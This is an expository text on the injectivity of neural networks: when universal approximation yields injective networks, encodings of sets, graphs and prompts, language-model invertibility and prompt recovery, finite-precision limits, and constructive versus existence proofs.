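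Yang and colleagues construct similar crossings for n inputs and 2n outputs. Reducing the number of outputs does not remove this obstruction. If an injective map approximated the first few coordinates of such a target, adding the remaining coordinates would give an injective approximation of the whole target, which the crossing rules out. So a family of networks with 2n outputs or fewer can be universal only if some of its members are not injective.

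Extra outputs can't always make a map injective, even when the designer can choose them freely. Squaring a complex number doubles its angle, so opposite points on the unit circle have the same square. If we add any continuous function h on the circle as a third output, h(x) − h(−x) changes sign as x moves halfway round, so it must be zero somewhere, and there two opposite points agree in all three outputs. In *The Minimal Width of Neural Networks and Immersions of Real Projective Space*, Chu and Weinkove (2026) prove that if a smooth map is close enough to the squaring map on a ring around the circle, adding a smooth third output can't make it injective. They also construct maps with this property for n = 3, 4, 7 and 8 inputs, where even n − 1 extra outputs are too few.

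### Injective networks with enough outputs

With at least 2n + 1 outputs, these obstructions disappear. Puthawala and colleagues proved that for every continuous function f, injective or not, from n inputs to m ≥ 2n + 1 outputs, every compact set and every tolerance, there is a ReLU network that is within the tolerance of f on the set and injective on the whole input space.

The proof begins with an ordinary ReLU network F that approximates f to within half the tolerance and may map different inputs to the same output. Attaching a scaled copy of the input gives H(x) = (αx, F(x)) for some α > 0. H is injective because its first n coordinates determine x, but it has n + m outputs, n more than the required m.

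To remove the surplus, we project along n directions, one after another, losing one dimension each time. A projection merges H(x) and H(y) only if the line between them is parallel to the direction of projection, so every direction to avoid comes from a pair (x, y). A pair has 2n coordinates, and ReLU networks are Lipschitz, which means that the distance between two outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. The directions to avoid therefore form a set of dimension at most 2n. In a space of D dimensions, the directions form a sphere of dimension D − 1. If D − 1 is greater than 2n, a random direction is safe with probability 1. The last projection, from m + 1 dimensions to m, has the smallest D, so the condition is m > 2n.

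For example, with one input and three outputs, H traces a path in four-dimensional space. The possible directions form a three-dimensional sphere, and the directions to avoid form a subset of dimension at most two.

The directions must also be close to the first n coordinate axes, so that the projections discard the copy of the input and barely change F. Apart from a slight linear distortion of the outputs, the finished network is F(x) plus a small linear function of x. Adding 0.0001x made the flat network for x³ injective in the same way. A small linear term cannot make the sine injective, since sin x + 0.01x still rises and falls, but with 2n + 1 outputs almost every small linear term works.

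Puthawala and colleagues point out that the order of the steps is crucial. If one first made f injective and then approximated it with a network, the proof could fail, because an arbitrarily small deformation of an injective map can be non-injective. The common argument contains this mistake. Its conclusion is still true when there are at least 2n + 1 outputs, whether or not f is injective.

With fewer outputs, an injective target may still have an injective network nearby, but showing this requires some other property of the target. With one input and one output, f is strictly increasing or decreasing, so a ReLU network that joins points on its graph with straight lines is also strictly increasing or decreasing, and therefore injective.

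Injectivity alone also doesn't ensure that the outputs are far enough apart to be useful. The second part of the theorem gives a network whose outputs at x and y differ by at least C|x − y| on a ball of inputs. The constant C contains the factor ε₂ⁿ, where n is the input dimension and ε₂ is the additional approximation error allowed. For n = 10 and ε₂ = 0.01, this factor is 10⁻²⁰, whereas standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. A bound this small does not rule out a computer returning the same output for two different inputs.

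The condition on the number of outputs applies only in finite dimensions. Neural operators are networks whose inputs and outputs are whole functions, such as the temperature at every point of a region. In *Globally injective and bijective neural operators*, Furuya, Puthawala and colleagues (2023) proved that injective neural operators can approximate, on any compact set, every continuous operator that maps bounded sets to bounded sets, whatever the number of input and output functions. This is possible because an infinite list of coordinates can make room for a copy of the input. They compare this to Hilbert's hotel, which has infinitely many rooms and can take more guests even when full.

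### Are non-injective maps rare?

Another way to rescue the common argument is to claim that non-injective maps are so rare that a network is unlikely to be one. Wang (2025) makes a precise claim of this kind in *A General Method for Proving Networks Universal Approximation Property*, using the topological notion of a meagre set. A set of functions is nowhere dense if every ball of functions contains a smaller ball disjoint from the set. A meagre set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets.

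For each positive whole number k, Wang considers the set of continuous maps that give the same output to some pair of inputs at least 1/k apart. Every non-injective map belongs to at least one of these sets. If a map is outside the k-th set, its η(1/k) is positive, so every map closer to it than η(1/k)/2 is also outside the set. If an arbitrarily small change can also move any map out of the set, the set is nowhere dense. If this holds for every k, the non-injective maps form a meagre set.

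Wang puts no condition on the number of outputs, and without one the claim is false. With one input and one output, every continuous function within ½ of the sine on [−π, π] is non-injective, so the non-injective functions contain a ball. The proof fails where it adds a small multiple of the input to separate a pair that the map merges, because it doesn't show that all other pairs stay separate. For example, sin x + 0.01x separates 0 from π but merges other pairs. The claim is correct for d inputs and at least 2d + 1 outputs, since Puthawala and colleagues' theorem then supplies the small changes needed. But Wang's main theorem concerns networks whose modules have as many outputs as inputs, so the corrected claim doesn't cover it.

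Even where non-injective maps are meagre, it doesn't follow that there is an injective network near the target. Wang's proof sketch argues that networks are dense, and so are maps that send inputs with different target values to different outputs, so the two sets must share a member near the target. But two dense sets can be disjoint, as the rational and irrational numbers are. The ReLU networks that are constant on some small patch of the input set are also dense, and none of them is injective.

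The set of all ReLU networks, of every size, is meagre in the continuous functions because each network has only finitely many parameters. Non-injective maps could therefore still be common among networks, even though they are rare among all continuous functions. A more informative question is how many choices of parameters give an injective network. Puthawala and colleagues answer this for one kind of architecture, which alternates random weight matrices with injective subnetworks. If the output of every random matrix has at least 2n + 1 dimensions, the whole network is injective with probability 1.

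### Building injectivity into a layer

A designer can also make every layer injective, which makes the whole network injective. This is easy with an injective activation function such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small positive constant instead of replacing them with 0. The layer is then injective whenever its weight matrix is injective. Inverting the layer may still be unstable if the constant is close to 0.

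The ordinary ReLU loses information about negative values, so it needs more units. A unit is active at an input if its weighted sum there is positive. Puthawala and colleagues proved that a ReLU layer without biases is injective on the whole n-dimensional input space if and only if the weight vectors of the active units span that space at every input where no weighted sum is 0. No unit is active at both x and −x, and each of these inputs needs at least n active units, so the layer needs at least 2n outputs. A layer with 2n outputs can be enough. If it computes max(xᵢ, 0) and max(−xᵢ, 0) for every coordinate, subtracting the second from the first gives xᵢ.

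This lower bound applies to injectivity on the whole input space, not on a compact set. If every coordinate lies between −1 and 1, a layer that computes max(xᵢ + 1, 0) for each coordinate just adds 1 to it, so the layer is injective with only n outputs. Within a deep network, a layer only has to be injective on the values that earlier layers produce.

Layers with random weights need more outputs than designed layers. For independent Gaussian weights and no biases, Puthawala and colleagues showed that, as the number of inputs n grows with the ratio of outputs to inputs m/n fixed, the probability of injectivity tends to 0 if the ratio is at most 3.3 and to 1 if it is at least 10.5. Xie (2026) has since proved in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* that a sharp threshold separates these two outcomes. The threshold is at least 4 and below 7, and numerical calculations put it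 near 6.698. This suggests that a random layer with 1,000 inputs needs about 6,700 outputs, compared with 2,000 for a designed layer.

A ratio of 2 is too small for random weights because injectivity depends on the worst input. For a fixed input, each unit is active with probability ½, so about n of the 2n units are active. Some other input will have far fewer. Earlier researchers had recommended a ratio of 2.1, which is enough to invert a random layer around one given point. Puthawala and colleagues tested that ratio on images of handwritten digits and found a direction with too few active units. Images blended far enough towards that direction could no longer be recovered uniquely.

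They also tested image generators, which turn a random code into a picture. They trained ordinary generators and generators that were injective by design on two collections of face photographs, together with a second network that recovered the code from the picture. The recovered codes matched the original distribution better with the injective generators, with a squared distance of 18.59 instead of 33.85 on the first collection and 9.87 instead of 19.63 on the second. Measured by Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better, the injective generator's pictures were better on the first collection (39.33 against 50.56) but worse on the second (61.22 against 47.23).

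### The cost of checking a given layer

If a layer was not designed to be injective, finding out whether it is can take a great deal of computation. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that the problem is coNP-complete for a single ReLU layer, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the layer's size unless P = NP. A non-injective layer has a set of units that are the only active ones in some region and whose weight vectors do not span the input space. Such a set is a short proof that the layer is not injective, but it can be hard to find or rule out.

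Their proof translates a problem about directed graphs into one about whether a layer is injective. Each arrow from point i to point j becomes a unit that computes max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0), with one of the coordinates fixed at 0. The layer is non-injective exactly when deleting some set of arrows that contains no cycle disconnects the graph. Each unit takes at most two inputs, so the problem is hard even for very sparse layers.

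Froese and colleagues also give an algorithm whose running time is (d + 1)ᵈ, where d is the number of inputs, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the layer. The first factor is 7,776 for 5 inputs, about 26 billion for 10, and about 10²²⁷⁰ for the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image. A much faster method is unlikely, because the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about the difficulty of logical satisfiability problems, implies that the worst-case time must grow exponentially with the combined number of inputs and outputs.

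Deep networks are at least as hard to check. It is not known whether a non-injective deep network always has a short proof that it is not injective, because a later layer may merge values that the earlier layers never produce. These are worst-case results, and some layers are easy to check. If a layer's weight vectors come in opposite pairs, it is enough to check that they span the input space. Ordinary training does not produce such pairs unless the designer builds them into the layer.

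## Injective encodings of sets, graphs and text

If a network reduces two different collections of objects to the same short list of numbers, its later layers must produce the same output for both. Designers of networks for sets and graphs therefore want the reduction to be injective, and they have cited the universal approximation theorem to argue that it can be. For language models, a different argument gives a stronger result.

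### Adding up codes

A network that takes a set as input should give the same output regardless of the order of the elements. In *Deep Sets*, Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) proposed networks of the form ρ(φ(x₁) + … + φ(x_M)), where φ encodes each element and ρ computes the output from the sum of the codes. The sum doesn't depend on order, but different collections must also have different sums.

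Consider multisets, which are collections that may contain repeats, with at most nine members drawn from the elements a, b and c. If the codes for a, b and c are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the multiset {a, a, c} has the sum 0.201. Each digit after the decimal point is the number of copies of one element, so different multisets have different sums.

Zaheer and colleagues used a similar code for any countable universe, meaning one whose elements can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as the fractions can. They gave element k the code 4⁻ᵏ. Summing the codes separates all sets but not all multisets, as Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues point out in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019). For example, four copies of element 2 add up to 4/16 = 1/4, which is also the code of element 1. If every multiset has fewer than N members, the code N⁻ᵏ gives different multisets different sums.

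The argument so far involves no networks. Zaheer and colleagues add that "replacing φ and ρ by universal approximators leaves matters unchanged". This is correct for the elements a, b and c, because φ has to be right at only three points and ρ at 220 possible sums, and a network can fit any finite list of values exactly.

The universal approximation theorem does not apply to this code when the elements are all the fractions between 0 and 1, because the code is discontinuous at every fraction. Suppose ½ is element 1, with code 0.1. Nearly all the fractions close to ½ have high numbers and therefore codes close to 0. The code jumps at ½, so any continuous network has a worst-case error of at least 0.05.

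Wagstaff and colleagues proved that if a code φ assigns one number to each fraction, and the sums of these numbers distinguish all sets of fractions, including infinite sets, then φ is discontinuous at every fraction. The code φ(q) cannot be 0, because adding q to a set would then leave the sum unchanged. If φ were continuous at q, infinitely many nearby fractions would have codes with the same sign as φ(q) and at least half its size, and the sum of those codes would be infinite.

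This proof depends on the infinite sets. For finite multisets of rational numbers, the smooth code φ(x) = eˣ works, because the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem implies that powers of e with distinct rational exponents satisfy no nontrivial linear equation with integer coefficients. A code on a countable universe can therefore be both injective and continuous, but the code in the original proof is only injective.

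### Sets of real numbers

When the elements are real numbers, the number of outputs of φ matters. For sets of exactly M numbers between 0 and 1, Zaheer and colleagues used φ(x) = (1, x, x², …, xᴹ). With M = 2, the pairs {0.2, 0.6} and {0.4, 0.4} both add up to 0.8, but their squares add up to 0.40 and 0.32, respectively. For any pair, the sum s and the sum of squares q give the product, (s² − q)/2, and the sum and product determine the pair. For larger M, the power sums determine a polynomial whose roots are the elements.

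This code is continuous and its domain is compact, so universal approximation applies. Networks of this form can approximate every continuous function of M-element sets that ignores order. However, the approximate code inside such a network may still map some different sets to the same value.

The first output of φ is always 1, so its sum over the elements is always M, and the other M outputs are enough to tell sets apart. Wagstaff and colleagues extended this to sets of up to M elements and proved that fewer outputs are not enough, even to compute the maximum exactly with continuous φ and ρ. If the sum of φ over a set determines the set's maximum, two sets with equal sums have the same largest element. Removing it from both leaves equal sums again, and repeating the step shows that the sets are identical, so the sum is injective. This requires at least M outputs, because sorted lists of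 M numbers fill an M-dimensional region and no continuous map sends such a region injectively into fewer dimensions.

Approximating the maximum is much easier than computing it exactly. The function (1/t) log(Σ e^(tx)) uses only one sum and exceeds the maximum of M elements by at most (log M)/t, which is below 0.005 for 100 elements and t = 1,000.

Recovering the whole set is harder, even approximately. A pair of numbers between 0 and 1, sorted by size, is a point in a triangle that contains a circle of radius 0.29. Any continuous code that maps each pair to a single number must give the same number to two opposite points on that circle. The decoder then returns the same output for both pairs, so it is off by at least 0.29 for one of them.

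### Graphs and countable features

A graph neural network works on nodes joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each node has a list of numbers called its features, and each layer updates them using the node's current features and those of its neighbours. The neighbours' features form a multiset.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, compared these networks with the Weisfeiler–Leman test, a procedure from 1968 for telling graphs apart. The test gives every node a label, then repeatedly replaces each label with a new one that encodes the old label and the multiset of the neighbours' labels. If the labels of two graphs ever differ, the graphs are different. Xu and colleagues proved that no such network can separate graphs that the test cannot, and that a network with enough layers matches the test if the way it combines features is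 injective. Averaging is not injective, because two neighbours of type a have the same average as three.

They next proved that an injective combination exists if the features are countable and the number of neighbours is bounded, using the code N⁻ᵏ. To distinguish a node from its neighbours, they multiplied the node's code by 1 + ε, where ε is irrational. Without this factor, a node a with neighbour b has the same encoding as a node b with neighbour a. Computers store only rational numbers, but a suitable rational ε exists when there are finitely many features, because each pair of neighbourhoods rules out at most one value of ε.

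The argument is sound up to its last step, which claims that multilayer perceptrons, which are ordinary networks with hidden layers, can "model and learn" the code "thanks to the universal approximation theorem". The theorem has no bearing on learning. It also doesn't guarantee that a network can model the code, because a countable set need not be compact and a network close to an injective function need not be injective.

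If there are finitely many input features and the graphs have bounded size, only finitely many features can occur at any layer, and a small enough tolerance keeps all the sums distinct, though it may have to be very small. With ten features and up to 20 neighbours, N is 21 and the smallest code is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The errors of up to 20 codes add up in each of the two sums being compared, so each code must be accurate to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Giving every feature its own output avoids the need for such precision, and Xu and colleagues note that addition alone is then injective.

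The step fails for ReLU networks when the features are whole numbers, which are countable but unbounded. A ReLU network φ with one input is a straight line beyond its last corner, so φ(k) + φ(k + 2) = 2φ(k + 1) for every large enough k. Summing φ over the multisets {k, k + 2} and {k + 1, k + 1} then gives the same result, whatever the size of the network. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) cautioned that perceptrons may be unable to approximate the code and keep it injective when there are infinitely many features.

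Xu and colleagues left real-valued features to future work. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) reports a later result that a node with such features needs as many separate aggregators as it has neighbours, which matches the M in Wagstaff and colleagues' result. Citing papers often omit the conditions. *Alleviating Limited Effectiveness and Multi-Class Collapse in Deep Graph-level Clustering* (2026) states that summation "guarantees the injectivity of the aggregation function over multisets", but plain summation maps both {1, 3} and {2, 2} to 4.

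Xu and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence for summation than for multilayer perceptrons, because most of the gain in accuracy on two collections of Reddit discussion threads came from replacing averages with sums. Every node in these threads had the same feature, and networks that averaged scored 50.0 and 20.0 per cent, no better than guessing among two and five classes. Networks that summed scored 92.4 and 57.5 per cent with a multilayer perceptron, and 90.0 and 55.1 per cent with a single ReLU layer. The single layer did nearly as well even though such a layer, if it has no biases, always gives {1, 1, 1, 1, 1} and {2, 3} the same encoding.

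### The finite witness theorem

Amir, Gortler and colleagues (2023) object in *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* that the approximation argument does not bound the number of units needed for injectivity, which may be infinite. They prove injectivity directly for analytic activation functions. A function is analytic if it equals a power series near each point. The logistic sigmoid and tanh are analytic, but the ReLU is not, because of its corner. An analytic function on a connected region is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero.

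Let φ(x) = σ(Ax + b) be a single layer, where σ is analytic and not a polynomial, and encode a multiset by summing φ over its points. For multisets of at most n points in d dimensions, 2·n·d + 1 outputs make this encoding injective for almost all weights A and biases b (the exceptions have volume zero). For 20 points in three dimensions, 121 outputs are enough, and any continuous encoding needs at least 60. If the points come from a countable set, one output is enough.

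The universal approximation theorem supplies the first of the proof's two steps. Suppose two multisets had equal sums for every unit σ(a · x + b). Every network with one hidden layer would then have the same sum over both multisets, and by density so would every continuous function. But summing a continuous function that is 1 at one element and 0 at all the others counts the copies of that element, so the multisets would be identical. Hence, for any two different multisets, some unit has different sums.

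The finite witness theorem then shows that 2·n·d + 1 random units separate all pairs at once. A pair of multisets has at most 2·n·d coordinates. Each random unit lowers the dimension of the set of still-merged pairs by at least one, because an analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of lower dimension. After 2·n·d units, at most isolated pairs remain merged, and one more unit separates those.

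Summing a ReLU network's outputs over the elements of a multiset cannot give an injective encoding when the elements are real-valued. Every such network is linear on some small region, and if x − δ and x + δ lie in that region, with δ > 0, then {x − δ, x + δ} and {x, x} have the same sum of outputs. Adding units makes the regions smaller but does not remove them.

An analytic code φ gives such multisets nearly equal sums. The sums differ by roughly δ² times the second derivative of φ, so for δ = 0.001 the difference is around a millionth. Amir and colleagues proved that if φ is differentiable at even one point, the distance between sums has no lower bound proportional to the distance between multisets.

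Amir and colleagues also compared graph networks with the Weisfeiler–Leman test on 600 graphs. With one feature per node, networks with analytic activations agreed with the test on every graph, while ReLU networks failed on 17. With 100 features, the ReLU networks did not fail on any. The smallest gap between features that the analytic networks separated was about 10⁻⁷, compared with a typical gap of 0.1. They explicitly do not claim that analytic activations perform better in practice.

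### Language models and almost all parameters

A language model receives a prompt, which is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) from a fixed vocabulary. In a decoder-only transformer, the usual design, each layer computes a list of numbers called a hidden state for each token, using only that token and the ones before it. The model predicts the next token from the final layer's hidden state for the last token.

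Several components of a transformer are not injective. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the average from a list of numbers before rescaling it, so (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) give the same result. For this reason, *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) concludes that typical language models are not strictly invertible, only invertible on restricted inputs. Prompts are one such restricted set, because there are finitely many of them and the different values they produce may remain different after passing through these components.

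Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts have different last hidden states with probability one, both at the start of training and after any finite number of steps. The theorem has these assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Hidden states have at least four numbers, and every block has at least one attention head.
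- The activation function is analytic, as it was in all 18 model families that they checked.
- The initial parameters are random, from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training uses gradient descent on the standard prediction loss, on single examples or batches, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The last condition leaves out Adam, the optimiser that developers more commonly use for language models.

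For two prompts, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last hidden states when the parameters are θ. Every component is analytic in the parameters, so h is too, and it is therefore zero either for all parameters or only on a set of volume zero. A single setting with h > 0 rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off every layer and give the two endings different input embeddings. If they differ only earlier, one attention head is set to copy information from the first position where they differ to the last position. The set of parameters that give both prompts the same last hidden state therefore has volume zero. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the set of parameters for which this happens to any pair also has volume zero.

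A model with one weight w shows why the activation function matters. The unit tanh(wx) maps the inputs 1 and 2 to the same output only if w = 0, while max(wx, 0) does so for every w ≤ 0, which is half of all settings.

The starting points from which gradient descent reaches the exceptional set in a finite number of steps have volume zero, provided the step size η is below 1. One step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss. This map can send a region of positive volume to a set of volume zero only where the determinant of its matrix of derivatives is zero. At θ = 0 the determinant equals (1 − η²‖w‖²)ᵈ, where d is the length of a hidden state and w is the difference between a uniform prediction and the correct one. For a single correct token, ‖w‖ is below 1, so the determinant is positive there when η < 1. Because it is analytic and not zero everywhere, it vanishes only on a set of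 volume zero. Elsewhere the step is locally reversible, so the points that one step sends into the exceptional set also have volume zero. Repeating this argument extends the result to any finite number of steps.

The arguments of Zaheer and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues show at most that some parameters make the encoding injective, and training may never reach them. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem covers almost all parameters, including trained ones, and its proof does not use universal approximation. The proof still includes an existence step, which shows that at least one parameter setting separates two prompts, and then uses analyticity to extend the conclusion to almost all other settings. Amir and colleagues' result also covers almost all parameters, but its proof uses universal approximation as one step.

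The stronger result is also less informative about what the model computes, because even a transformer with random weights that produces gibberish is injective with probability one. The theorem also gives no minimum distance between hidden states, so a model can be injective and still map two different prompts to nearly identical hidden states.

### Collision tests and recovery of prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues measured these distances for 100,000 prompts sampled from web text, Wikipedia and computer code, comparing all of the roughly 5 billion pairs in each of several models. No two hidden states came within 10⁻⁶ of each other, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the final layer. The closest pairs they examined were pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

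In a more demanding test, they appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, and again found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma3-1B. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model. That matches Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, but GPT-2's 50,257 tokens give only about 13 billion. Both totals are tiny compared with the number of possible prompts, so the tests are better evidence about typical distances than about the absence of any collision.

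The SipIt algorithm recovers a prompt from the hidden states at all positions of one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps the first token fixed and searches for the second, and so on. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it needs at most TV trials. It still recovers the prompt if the errors in the states are less than half the smallest distance between the candidates' states.

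On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds. Trying tokens in random order took 3,890 seconds, so most of the speed came from using gradients to choose which token to try next. Recovery from the last hidden state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues offer no efficient method for it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also states that injectivity ensures a single correct answer and that the difficulty is computing it.

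### Finite precision

The theorem is about real numbers, but computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result from hidden states to the model's output probabilities and notes that this caveat still applies. A computer draws each initial weight from a finite list, so settings that merge prompts no longer have probability zero, and the theorem gives no estimate of how likely they are.

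Some long prompts must have exactly the same last hidden state, because there are more prompts than possible states. A hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each there are at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different states. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or nearly 2¹⁷, so prompts of 3,900 tokens already outnumber the states, and the model accepts prompts more than 30 times as long. With 32 bits per number, prompts outnumber states at about 7,800 tokens. SipIt avoids the problem because it uses a separate state for every token.

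*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) infers from the theorem that any system that stores or transmits hidden states handles a "functionally lossless copy of the user's input". This can be literally true for long prompts only if the system keeps more than the last hidden state.

Experiments with coarser rounding give different results depending on what is rounded. When Nikolaou and colleagues reduced the weights of several models to 4 bits, they found no collisions, and the smallest distances in the final layer grew. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports that rounding the hidden states of LLaMA-3 and Qwen models caused no collisions at 8 bits but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model whose hidden states can still take finely spaced values, while rounding the hidden states merges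 those that are close together.

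## Proofs of existence and methods of construction

Only some proofs of the universal approximation theorem include a way to calculate the network's parameters. Such proofs are usually called "constructive", but the word has three meanings. In constructive mathematics, a proof that something exists must contain a method for computing it, so deriving a contradiction from the assumption that it doesn't exist is not enough. In approximation theory, the word usually means an explicit recipe that turns full knowledge of the target into a list of weights. In machine learning, it often means a procedure that produces the network from a finite and perhaps inexact sample. Landgrebe and Smith use this last meaning when they object that the theorem doesn't establish whether training with finite data ever finds the parameters.

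The staircase proof is constructive in the sense that it gives an explicit recipe, but constructive mathematics does not accept a threshold function defined at every real number. Evaluating that function means deciding whether x is at least b, and if x equals b, no approximation of x can rule out that x is slightly smaller. A ReLU network that joins the same points with straight lines avoids the problem because a small error in x causes only a small error in the output.

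### Cybenko's proof by contradiction

Cybenko's proof relies on a test for failure, which is easiest to see in a case where networks do fail. The earlier example was x³ on the interval from −1 to 1, which units with σ(t) = t² cannot approximate with an error below ¼. To prove this, take any function f and compute

L(f) = f(1) − 2f(½) + 2f(−½) − f(−1).

L is 0 for every quadratic, and therefore for every network of such units, but it is 1.5 for x³. If a network G is within ε of x³, then L(x³ − G) is at most (1 + 2 + 2 + 1)ε = 6ε. Since L(G) is 0, L(x³ − G) equals 1.5, so ε is at least ¼.

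The coefficients 1, −2, 2 and −1 form a signed measure, which is a distribution of positive and negative amounts over the input set. Here the amounts sit at four points. In general they can be spread out, and L is then an integral. Cybenko shows that if networks are not dense, there must be a nonzero measure like this one, and that sigmoid units rule it out:

1. Let S be the set of all functions on the unit cube that networks with one hidden layer compute. Sums and multiples of functions in S are also in S. Suppose that S is not dense.
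2. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, there is a continuous linear map L from functions to numbers that is 0 on all of S but not 0 on every continuous function.
3. By the Riesz representation theorem, L(h) is the integral of h against some signed measure μ, which cannot be zero. So every unit σ(w · x + b) integrates to 0 against μ.
4. Replace w · x + b with λ(w · x + b) + φ and let λ grow. The unit's output tends to 1 where w · x + b is positive, to 0 where it is negative, and to σ(φ) on the boundary between the two regions. The integral remains 0 in the limit, so μ(positive side) + σ(φ) μ(boundary) = 0 for every φ. Since σ takes more than one value, both measures are 0.
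5. Every half-space therefore has measure 0. This doesn't yet make μ zero, because positive and negative amounts could cancel. But every slab between two parallel boundaries also has measure 0, and sums of slabs approximate the waves sin(w · x) and cos(w · x), so these integrate to 0 as well. Their integrals make up the Fourier transform of μ, and only the zero measure has a Fourier transform that is 0 everywhere. This contradicts step 3.

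The proof doesn't produce any weights, because neither the target function nor the tolerance appears in any of its steps. The argument is identical for x²/2 and for a function that scores photographs, so it can't contain the weights for either.

If the networks are dense and we know the target everywhere, a blind search will find a network that approximates the target as closely as we like. We list all networks with rational parameters and compare each with the target on a grid, using a bound on how fast both functions change to cover the gaps between grid points. Density guarantees that the search ends, but constructive mathematicians disagree about whether this counts as a construction, since the only reason to believe that the search ends is a proof by contradiction. The search is also useless in practice, because a network with one input and 100 hidden units has 300 parameters, and allowing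 each just ten values gives 10³⁰⁰ candidates.

### Proofs that come closer to a recipe

More direct proofs already existed in 1989. Cybenko had written one for networks with two hidden layers, and he credits Carroll and Dickinson, and separately Jones, with constructive arguments for a single hidden layer.

The proof by Hornik and colleagues is partly constructive. They first allow networks to multiply the outputs of units as well as add them. Sums and products of such networks are again such networks, so the Stone–Weierstrass theorem shows that they are dense. They then remove the products by using cosines, because the identity cos a · cos b = ½ cos(a + b) + ½ cos(a − b) turns a product into a sum. Finally, they approximate the cosines with squashing units. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem gives no coefficients, but Fourier analysis does for sums of cosines. Each coefficient is an integral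 of the target multiplied by a cosine, so calculating even one requires knowing the target's values throughout the cube.

An elementary proof need not be constructive. *An elementary proof of a universal approximation theorem* (Monico, 2024) uses only undergraduate analysis, but it requires three hidden layers and argues by contradiction. The proof assumes that the error of networks can approach some α > 0 but never go below it, and takes a network with an error below 4α/3. Monico shows that one more unit H in the third layer can be close to 1 wherever the network is too high by at least α/3, and close to 0 wherever it is too low by at least α/3. Subtracting αH from the output and adding α/2 brings the error below α, which is a contradiction.

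We can easily turn this argument into a procedure by repeating the correction. Each correction cuts the largest error by at least a quarter, so 17 corrections reduce an error of 1 to less than 0.01. But each correction depends on where the current network is too high and where it is too low, and finding those regions each time requires knowing the target's values everywhere.

Chi (2025), in *Constructive Universal Approximation and Sure Convergence for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, also builds a network by repeated correction. One version assumes the true distribution of inputs and outputs is fully known, and the other uses a finite sample. Each unit outputs 0 or 1 and takes at most two inputs from the layer below. The first version adds one final-layer unit at a time, always choosing the one that most reduces the remaining mean squared error over the true distribution. With p inputs and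 2 + log₂ p hidden layers, rounded up (six layers for ten inputs), such networks can approximate any measurable function.

The sample version replaces the true averages with averages over the examples. It tries randomly drawn candidates for each unit and keeps the best. Chi proves that, after enough rounds, this method reaches an optimal network for the sample with probability approaching one, and shows in an example with linear data that the number of rounds is reasonable. The method constructs a network from finite data, but an optimal network for the sample can still be wrong between the examples.

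### What a finite sample leaves undetermined

No procedure can rule out such errors from the sample alone. As the staircase with two extra units showed, functions that agree on every example can differ widely between examples. A procedure that receives only the examples returns the same network for all such functions, so if two of them differ by 1 at some input, the network's error there is at least ½ for one of them.

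An explicit recipe can work from finitely many values of the target, but only if something is also known about the target at all the other inputs, such as a bound on its slope. If the slope is at most 1, then 51 evenly spaced exact values determine the target to within 0.01, and joining them with straight lines gives a suitable ReLU network. With only 11 values, no procedure can guarantee an error below 0.05, because the target could rise or fall by that much halfway between two examples. The staircase recipe relies on the same kind of bound.

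Poggio and Girosi (1989), in *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*, describe learning as reconstructing a surface from scattered points. Collecting the examples only builds a lookup table. Generalising means estimating the height of the surface where there are no examples, which they do by assuming that the surface is smooth.

Hornik and colleagues were more optimistic about learning. They pointed to the method of sieves, a statistical technique that lets the number of hidden units grow with the number of examples, but slowly enough to avoid overfitting. One of them, Halbert White, had used it to show that networks can learn the approximations whose existence they had proved. His guarantee applies only as the number of examples grows without limit, and the method assumes that one can find the best-fitting network of each size.

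### The dispute over Kolmogorov's theorem

Kolmogorov's exact formula for a continuous function on a cube is:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ gⱼ(h₁ⱼ(x₁) + … + hₙⱼ(xₙ)), with j running from 1 to 2n + 1.

With two variables, the formula uses ten inner functions h and five outer functions g, all continuous. The inner functions are the same for every target function f, while the outer functions depend on f. Robert Hecht-Nielsen suggested in 1987 that the formula describes a neural network with two hidden layers. Girosi and Poggio replied in *Representation Properties of Networks* (1989) that the theorem is irrelevant to networks, and explained their reasons at length in the memo on approximation and learning.

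One objection is that the inner functions are extremely rough, while a network has to be smooth to generalise and tolerate noise. A different proof couldn't always avoid this, since Anatoli Vitushkin had shown in 1954 that some functions of several variables have no such representation with differentiable functions of one variable. The other objection, which Hornik and colleagues shared, is that g changes with the target instead of having adjustable parameters. Poggio and Girosi add that g takes at least as many bits to describe as the target.

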